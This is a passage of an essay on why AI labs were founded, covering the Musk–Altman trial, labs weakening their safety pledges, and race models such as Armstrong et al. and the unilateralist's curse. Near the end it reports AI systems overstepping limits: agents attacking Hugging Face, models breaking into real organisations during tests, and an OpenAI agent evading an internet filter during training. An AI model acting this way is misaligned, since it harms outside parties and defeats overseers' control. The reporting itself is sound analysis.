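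According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary on LessWrong, Hassabis also made it a condition of the 2014 sale that Google would never make the kind of military deal it has now made. Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons, and an employee who tried to prevent the agreement has resigned. The commentary is hostile to the agreement, and the exact terms of the sale are not public. But a seller's condition is hard to enforce once the buyer owns the company and employs the seller.

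### "Someone other than Google"

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent Musk an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces in full. Altman wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The project would aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

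In three sentences of his email, Altman argued that AI was inevitable and that a new lab was therefore needed. He did not consider whether a second serious competitor would make Google work faster.

Musk already had his own reason to distrust Google. He testified in 2026 that when he once asked its co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk said Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that remark. His testimony gives only his side of this private conversation.

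*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released emails, includes the founders' first plan for governing the lab. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide. Altman added that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. Musk agreed to everything. By November the plan had changed to a nonprofit whose board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Altman later became chief executive and kept his board seat, so he held both of the roles he had suggested separating.

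OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 and was competing with DeepMind from its first day. Musk had insisted on announcing a billion dollars in funding, because a hundred million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. He eventually gave about $38 million. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but he gave no example of anything Hassabis had done to justify this.

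OpenAI's launch announcement promised to spread AI widely. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court's release warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to Musk that "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits of AI. He wrote that it would be fine to stop sharing the science later, but that sharing was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruiting. Musk answered "Yup". Within a month of the launch, the founders had privately accepted a much narrower meaning of openness than most people would have taken from the company's name.

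### The email of 20 September 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers had learned from a project on the video game Dota that they would need far more computing power than expected. In July Sutskever listed what the lab needed, including "an overwhelming hardware advantage", and estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. No charity was likely to raise that much. The founders and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company and spent six weeks negotiating over who would control it.

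OpenAI (2024) has published many of the messages. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. In an email about the board, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board of 12 to 16 people, or more if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world, and expected to have about a quarter of the influence. He thought that he and his co-founders should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed them. On 15 September his wealth manager registered the company.

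Five days later Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to both Musk and Altman. They admitted that they had kept their concerns to themselves because they feared losing both men as partners. They wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world, because planning for success had seemed hubristic.

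They objected that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said he did not want that, but they thought the negotiation had shown that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They therefore expected him to keep control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they disagreed because once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual in it.

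They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk was afraid that Hassabis might create one, and so were they. They argued that it therefore made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could design one that ruled this out. Their objection doesn't depend on Musk being a bad man, and it would apply to anyone in his position, including either of them.

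They were nearly as blunt with Altman. They had not been able to trust his judgement fully, they said, because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for the quantity a system is designed to minimise. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, when his stated reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

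Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. "Discussions are over," he wrote. Altman replied the next morning in one line that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but he answered none of the questions about his motives.

The email had some effect. The founders refused to give Musk sole control even though he was their largest donor, and their reason was the one they had given for founding OpenAI. The email had less effect on Altman, who had seemed safer than Musk because he had held out against him. Sutskever and Brockman praised Altman in the same email as a genuine counterbalance.

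### Two accounts of the break

Musk and OpenAI give different accounts of 2017. OpenAI says he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive, and walked away when he did not get them. He then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and in January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He resigned the following month.

Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) reports Musk's version, given under oath. He testified that initial control seemed reasonable because he was providing almost all the money, and that new investors would have diluted his control. He said the talks about a for-profit company were only brainstorming, and that the others really wanted to get rich from a project that was meant to serve the public.

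Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman disputed the claim about temporary control in his own testimony. According to Altman, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman also said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk replied that maybe it should pass to his children. Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026) reports that Altman put Musk's demand at 90 per cent, well above the 50 to 60 per cent in the messages of September 2017.

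The documents mostly support OpenAI on control. Musk claimed control in an email, and he had a company registered for the purpose. The same email supports his account of how long that control would last, but if Altman is right about the contract, Musk was asking the others to rely on his word.

Musk has a better case on honesty. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It says Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept new terms from Musk, and turned them down because accepting them would have been deceptive. That explanation fits the passages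 about lying, but it accounts less well for another line, in which Brockman expects that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a for-profit company.

Brockman answered Musk's January 2018 email with a list of ways to keep what he called the moral high ground. He wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". The founders had feared that a company with shareholders would build AGI, but they could not afford to compete with such a company without taking on investors. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft put in its first billion dollars that year.

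### Anthropic and xAI

Seven former leaders of OpenAI then founded Anthropic in 2021 (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues for doing research at the frontier because many of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and people who want to solve them need such systems to study. This argument supports having access to frontier models more clearly than it supports building them. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have since studied frontier models without training any, though they depend on the labs' permission.

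Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to reassure people that it would not simply join the race. In the policy, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities.

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asking all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider the public as well as its shareholders. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. At the trial, he warned of AI "killing us all" and said that the only protection was to deny it to people who wanted to profit from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself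 as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Musk responded to the charge of inconsistency by saying that a founder may choose either form at the start but may not turn a charity into a business later. That is a fair point about charity law, but it does not fit his claim that AI must be kept from people who want to profit from it.

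### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board kept the legal power to dismiss its chief executive after 2019, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Sutskever, who sat on the board, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to his testimony as reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

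Other witnesses at the trial described similar behaviour. Helen Toner, then a director, said that no single incident led to the dismissal, and cited a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto's live coverage (2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman.

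These witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and two of them had since founded competitors. But Sutskever testified that he owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging the company.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run both companies. Sutskever then changed sides and signed the letter, which he said he did to save the company from destruction. McCauley and Toner left the board.

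In 2017 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and they disagreed. The events of 2023 suggest that Musk was partly right. OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving together to rescue the chief executive, Sam Altman, from the board that was supposed to restrain him. They may have been right about Altman, but even so, people with jobs and shares at stake had the final say over directors who answered only to the mission.

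Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. The company promised at launch to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to use a business model that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that the world could see it and prepare, and that the company might change its plan. Gradual release may well be safer, but it would also expose the company to the pressure from customers and competitors that the original plan was meant to avoid.

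### Anthropic drops its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition matters most when the leading labs are close together. A company level with its nearest rival has no significant lead, so it carries on, and the rival could reason the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have been close for most of 2026, so the exception could apply most of the time.

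The change has a reasonable defence. If a careful lab stops alone and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be worse off, and rewriting a promise in public is more honest than quietly breaking it when the time comes. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The promise mattered because it applied when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

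### Musk v. Altman

The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk wanted $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, an end to the company's for-profit structure, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. He argued that they had betrayed a charity, while OpenAI argued that he was attacking a competitor he had failed to control.

Much of the testimony concerned who should have the final say. Altman told the jury that part of the reason for founding OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. An OpenAI employee said that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning his plan for AGI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

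The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered the day the court heard about OpenAI's internal safeguards. Rosie Campbell had worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI and was especially worried that a few companies would end up with most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI dissolved that team in 2024, along with its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of superintelligence. Campbell thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. McCauley said the directors came to doubt that they were overseeing the for-profit arm at all, just as the stakes were about to rise.

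David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the court that if the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true, OpenAI had departed from normal nonprofit practice in several ways. One of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more money. But the size of the endowment matters less for control than whether the nonprofit can overrule the company, and its directors lost the last time they tried to do so.

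After two hours, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk announced that he would appeal. He insists that the only open question is when Altman and Brockman stole the charity (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, a claim the verdict also leaves unsettled.

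### What became of the checks

All five companies offered some reason to trust them with a dangerous technology. The table lists the most important one in each case.

| Company | What its founders feared | Check on themselves | What became of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Dangerous AI and, at the sale, military use | An ethics board and a condition of the sale to Google | The Guardian could not find out who sat on the board; Google has opened its models to the US military |
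| OpenAI (2015) | Google, and a dictatorship under Hassabis | A nonprofit board able to dismiss the chief executive | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 and gave way within five days; OpenAI says the nonprofit still has control |
| Anthropic (2021) | A frontier without labs focused on safety | A pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| xAI (2023) | Google and OpenAI | A legal duty to consider the public | xAI gave up this status by May 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX |
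| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Commercial pressure | No product before a safe superintelligence | Sutskever said in 2025 that the plan might change |

Each company gave up or weakened its checks when keeping them would have meant losing money, speed or ownership, though the checks failed in different ways. Money was behind much of what happened at OpenAI, which needed billions for computing power and took on investors and employees who had reason to side with the chief executive. DeepMind's founders gave Google the final say when they sold it the company. Anthropic justified its change by citing its competitors, which it had also given as its reason for existing.

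### What the companies have to their credit

The strongest evidence in favour of these companies is their safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody can write down exactly what they want. Labs now use versions of the method in almost every chatbot, and it makes models much more likely to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The method also helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, a product good enough to start a commercial race. Nine years later, it is still hard to say whether the research made the world safer overall.

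Anthropic's 2023 policy also seems to have changed what other labs do. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These documents list the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, because the British government had asked the labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The frameworks have had practical effects. In September 2026 OpenAI classed a model, GPT-6 Astra, as a critical cybersecurity risk for the first time, based on a test it had written and marked itself. It restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers but still released the rest of the model.

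OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). After Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

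In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

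Shelving a flagship product is expensive, and OpenAI did it while preparing to go public. A company that cared only about winning would have been slower to stop. Anthropic also paused after it had dropped its pledge, so a lab may hold back without having promised to.

But most of these pauses followed accidents that the labs' own systems caused, and each lab decided for itself when to resume. Founders also don't have to fear extinction to delay a model. Mark Zuckerberg, who called such fears far-fetched in 2016, said in September 2026 that Meta had held back one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He suggested in the same remarks that the industry did not need to slow down.

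### The missing comparison

Nobody can say for certain whether these companies have reduced the danger, because nobody can observe the world without them. The evidence about what that world would be like is conflicting.

OpenAI very probably made AI products arrive sooner. Google had a capable chatbot in 2022 but had kept it from the public. A few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and Google released a rival within months. But Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these systems, in 2017 and published it for anyone to use. Some company would surely have built a large chatbot before long, though nobody knows whether it would have taken one year or five. A delay of that size could matter a great deal for safety.

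It is just as hard to know what Google would have done alone. It might have developed AI slowly and in private, with Hassabis in a position to insist on precautions. Or it might have created the dictatorship that Musk and his co-founders feared, and no outsider would have known enough to object. The emails show that the founders' fear was sincere, but they were competing with DeepMind for recruits, which gave them a strong motive to think badly of it.

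Five companies are also a small sample, and they are not independent of each other. OpenAI's founders and former staff started three of the other four, so one quarrel can explain several of the foundings. The sample leaves out people who had the same fears and decided not to start a lab.

It is easier to compare the founders' promises with what they later did, because that doesn't require imagining a different world. Their estimates of how well they would handle control of AI relied partly on predictions that they would stay a nonprofit, accept a board's verdict or stop when their safeguards fell behind. Those predictions were too optimistic, even though the people who made them understood the risk as well as anyone. A new founder who makes similar promises should give them much less weight when she estimates how much better she would do than whoever would otherwise control AI, unless someone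 else can hold her to them.

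## What happens when several people reason the same way

Someone considering the argument for taking charge usually treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. But some of those developers are considering the same argument, and they see her as the rival who shouldn't be trusted. If ten people each decide to lead because they fear the other nine, at most one will lead, and meanwhile all ten have a reason to work faster and less carefully than they would like.

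### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the losers were.

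Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit *µ* sets how much ability counts compared with cutting corners on safety. When *µ* is large, a gifted team can be careful and still win.

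In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and if it wins, its AI is now *ε* more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*. When the gain and the cost are equal, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. That happens at

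***s* = *µ*/(*en*)**,

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero, but five teams still face a 60 per cent chance.

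In the model, the argument for taking charge corresponds to enmity, *e*. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis might become a dictator, which amounts to an *e* close to 1. A founder may be right that a rival's success would be terrible, but believing this makes her more willing to gamble, and if her rival believes the same about her, both will gamble.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

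| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing their own or their rivals' ability makes things worse because teams can see when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can only win by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close risks losing if it is careful. More teams usually add danger too, but they can reduce it slightly when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

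All the teams in the model are willing to trade safety for speed, but a founder might object that she never would. Suppose two hostile teams are racing at *µ* = 1, neither knowing its own capability, and a third team that always insists on total safety joins them. Solving the equations again for this case gives the newcomer less than a 4 per cent chance of winning. The other two cut their safety from 0.50 to 0.48, because each is now slightly less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The chance of disaster stays at almost exactly 50 per cent, whereas it would rise to 67 per cent if the third team behaved like the others. So in this model, a founder who keeps her standards barely changes the risk, but one who abandons them to compete like everyone else raises it a lot.

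### Whether a careful lab slows the others

The 2013 model leaves out the possibility that a careful founder's example makes her rivals relax, as she might hope. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They too found that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Beyond a certain number of firms, the race goes on even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive can spend billions on building AI while sincerely warning about it and asking for regulation.

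Their results are more encouraging about careful competitors. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect, though in the abstract they say only that cautious public entry can help "in some environments". A firm's commitment also has to be convincing, and Anthropic's promise to pause, the best known in the industry, lasted less than two and a half years.

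Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one lab's restraint might achieve. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

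Gan calculated that, with three labs racing, a lab will accept an extra month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by about 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 of this. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the fear that a rival will win the race. If a rule bound all three labs equally, none could gain on the others by speeding up, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

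| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, one of which slows to the common rule's pace | not given | 57% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

When one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. That is a strong reason for an existing lab to slow down, even alone, though it reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. For someone deciding whether to found a lab, the relevant comparison is between two labs and three. Two racing labs carry a risk of 53 per cent, and adding a third that barely competes raises it to 57. This comparison is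 rough, because Gan spreads the industry's total hazard over however many labs there are, but it gives a careful founder no reason to think her entry makes the world safer.

These percentages are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25 per cent, which a common rule reduces to about 4 per cent. More importantly, neither his model nor the one from 2013 includes the possibility that a careful lab invents safety methods that its rivals then copy. Founders say this is much of the good they do, so the models are a better test of their hope of winning, or of setting a slower pace, than of their hope of improving safety at other labs.

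Gan found one other arrangement that slows the labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab published all its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger that its own research added. This is close to what OpenAI seemed to promise in 2015. But real labs publish late and withhold some of their work, and their foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also treats only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so it leaves out what malicious people might do with published research.

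### When shared danger holds people back

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why people who fear extinction might not restrain each other, even though they would all die together. If a catastrophe hits developers just as hard when a rival causes it, the fear of catastrophe doesn't affect their decision about whether to go first, so they race however terrible the outcome would be.

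Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing remains one, with the leader stopping at some distance beyond what is safe and waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, so what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other.

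Suppose that racing at full speed would raise the profits of two evenly matched firms by 4 per cent a year, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as capabilities can. If both firms slowed down to keep pace with safety knowledge, they would still get half of this growth, so they would give up 2 per cent a year. If the risk of disaster from racing is more than about 2 per cent a year, they are better off slowing down together. They might still not do so, because each might do better by racing while the other slows down.

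The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to society. People who accept the argument for taking charge say they care about this harm more than anything, so they ought to be unusually good at holding back together. If they race anyway, the most likely explanation is that they don't trust each other or can't see what the others are doing.

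When Fudenberg and Koh let the firms hide new capabilities for a while, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build a bigger lead before its rival noticed. The 2013 model found that knowledge increases the danger, but its teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that keep watching each other can also respond to cheating. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that countries have less reason to compete when they discover they are far apart, but may take more risks when they discover they are close. Racing also tends to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

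People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view. It argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race, that supporters of racing may overestimate the advantage of winning, and that racing increases several catastrophic risks, so it may not serve even the racer's own interests. A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also disputes the comparison. The distinction matters because in a true prisoner's dilemma, a lab would race even if it knew that its rivals would stop. If a lab would stop when its rivals did, an agreement that lets each side verify that the other has stopped could be enough to end the race.

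Real people may not be as calculating as the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind made more unsafe choices. Each participant built up only their own risk, not a shared one, so the game was milder than the real situation. But the result matches the 2013 model, in which a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. Both give a founder who expects to stay careful a reason to consider what she would do if she fell behind.

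### The unilateralist's curse

Rivalry drives all these races, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even among people who want only the common good.

Suppose a harmful act has a true value of −1, and five well-meaning people could each carry it out alone. Each estimates its value independently, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Each person wrongly approves of the act only if she overestimates its value by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five correctly reject it is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent. So the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 58 per cent, and with ten people it would be 82 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because only the person with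 the highest estimate has to approve of the act.

Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

One of the paper's examples comes close to the argument for taking charge of AI before someone more dangerous does. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat had acted for the sake of humanity, but he later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance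 that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Bostrom and colleagues offer three remedies. First, people who could each act alone can share what they know and try to agree. Second, if they can't agree, each can imagine being the most optimistic person in the group and ask whether the act still looks worthwhile. In one version of their model, each person should act only if her estimate of the act's value exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, or 1 when four could. At least one of four people would then take an act worth −1 about 9 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent. Third, people can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, by obeying the law or holding a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they had met to agree on safety rules.

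A vote among the heads of frontier labs would leave out everyone who could have founded a lab but thought it wrong to do so. The voters would all be people who had already decided in favour. The authors foresaw this defect, and they also raise the possibility that everyone the decision affects should have a vote.

They admit that history is a problem for their principle, because mavericks brought about much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a little more defiance. History is also a poor guide to existential risk,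 because if a unilateral act had ever killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasizes their admission about mavericks.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects only those who take their first estimate at face value, though people treat it as a flaw in all collective action. This is correct, and the paper's own thresholds show how to avoid the curse. But they help only if a founder actually adjusts that estimate, and in the 2015 email that proposed OpenAI, Altman did not ask why other people with the same fears had not started a lab.

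### How well the curse fits founding a lab

The unilateralist's curse fits the start of the AI race better than later entries into it. In the model, an act has the same value whoever performs it, and one person acting is enough to decide the outcome. If someone has already released rabbits in Australia, a second release changes little. But people who argue for taking charge of AI development believe it matters who leads. And the race was well under way when Anthropic and xAI began, so their founders could truthfully say that staying out would not prevent it.

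Later founders face a different form of the same problem. Each new lab may add some danger, so the harm depends on how many people found labs by mistake, rather than on whether anyone does. Suppose 100 people could each found a lab, and each lab would be worth −1 on the same scale as before. On average, about 16 people would go ahead, and they would be the ones who most overestimated the good their own labs would do. So a founder who is keen to start when equally well-informed people have declined should suspect that her estimate is too high.

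People in this field also don't make independent errors, because they read the same warnings and have worked in the same few companies. If all five judges in the original example made the same error, the harmful act would go ahead 16 per cent of the time instead of 58. But a vote would not lower that figure further, because all five would be wrong at the same time.

The curse can also prevent a good act when everyone has to agree to it. Suppose that a pause in AI development would truly be worth +1, but works only if all five leading labs join. If each lab is as prone to error as before, at least one will wrongly refuse 58 per cent of the time, and the pause will fail. One over-optimistic founder can therefore start a race or keep it going, and both mistakes lead to more building.

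### Whether everyone could follow the rule

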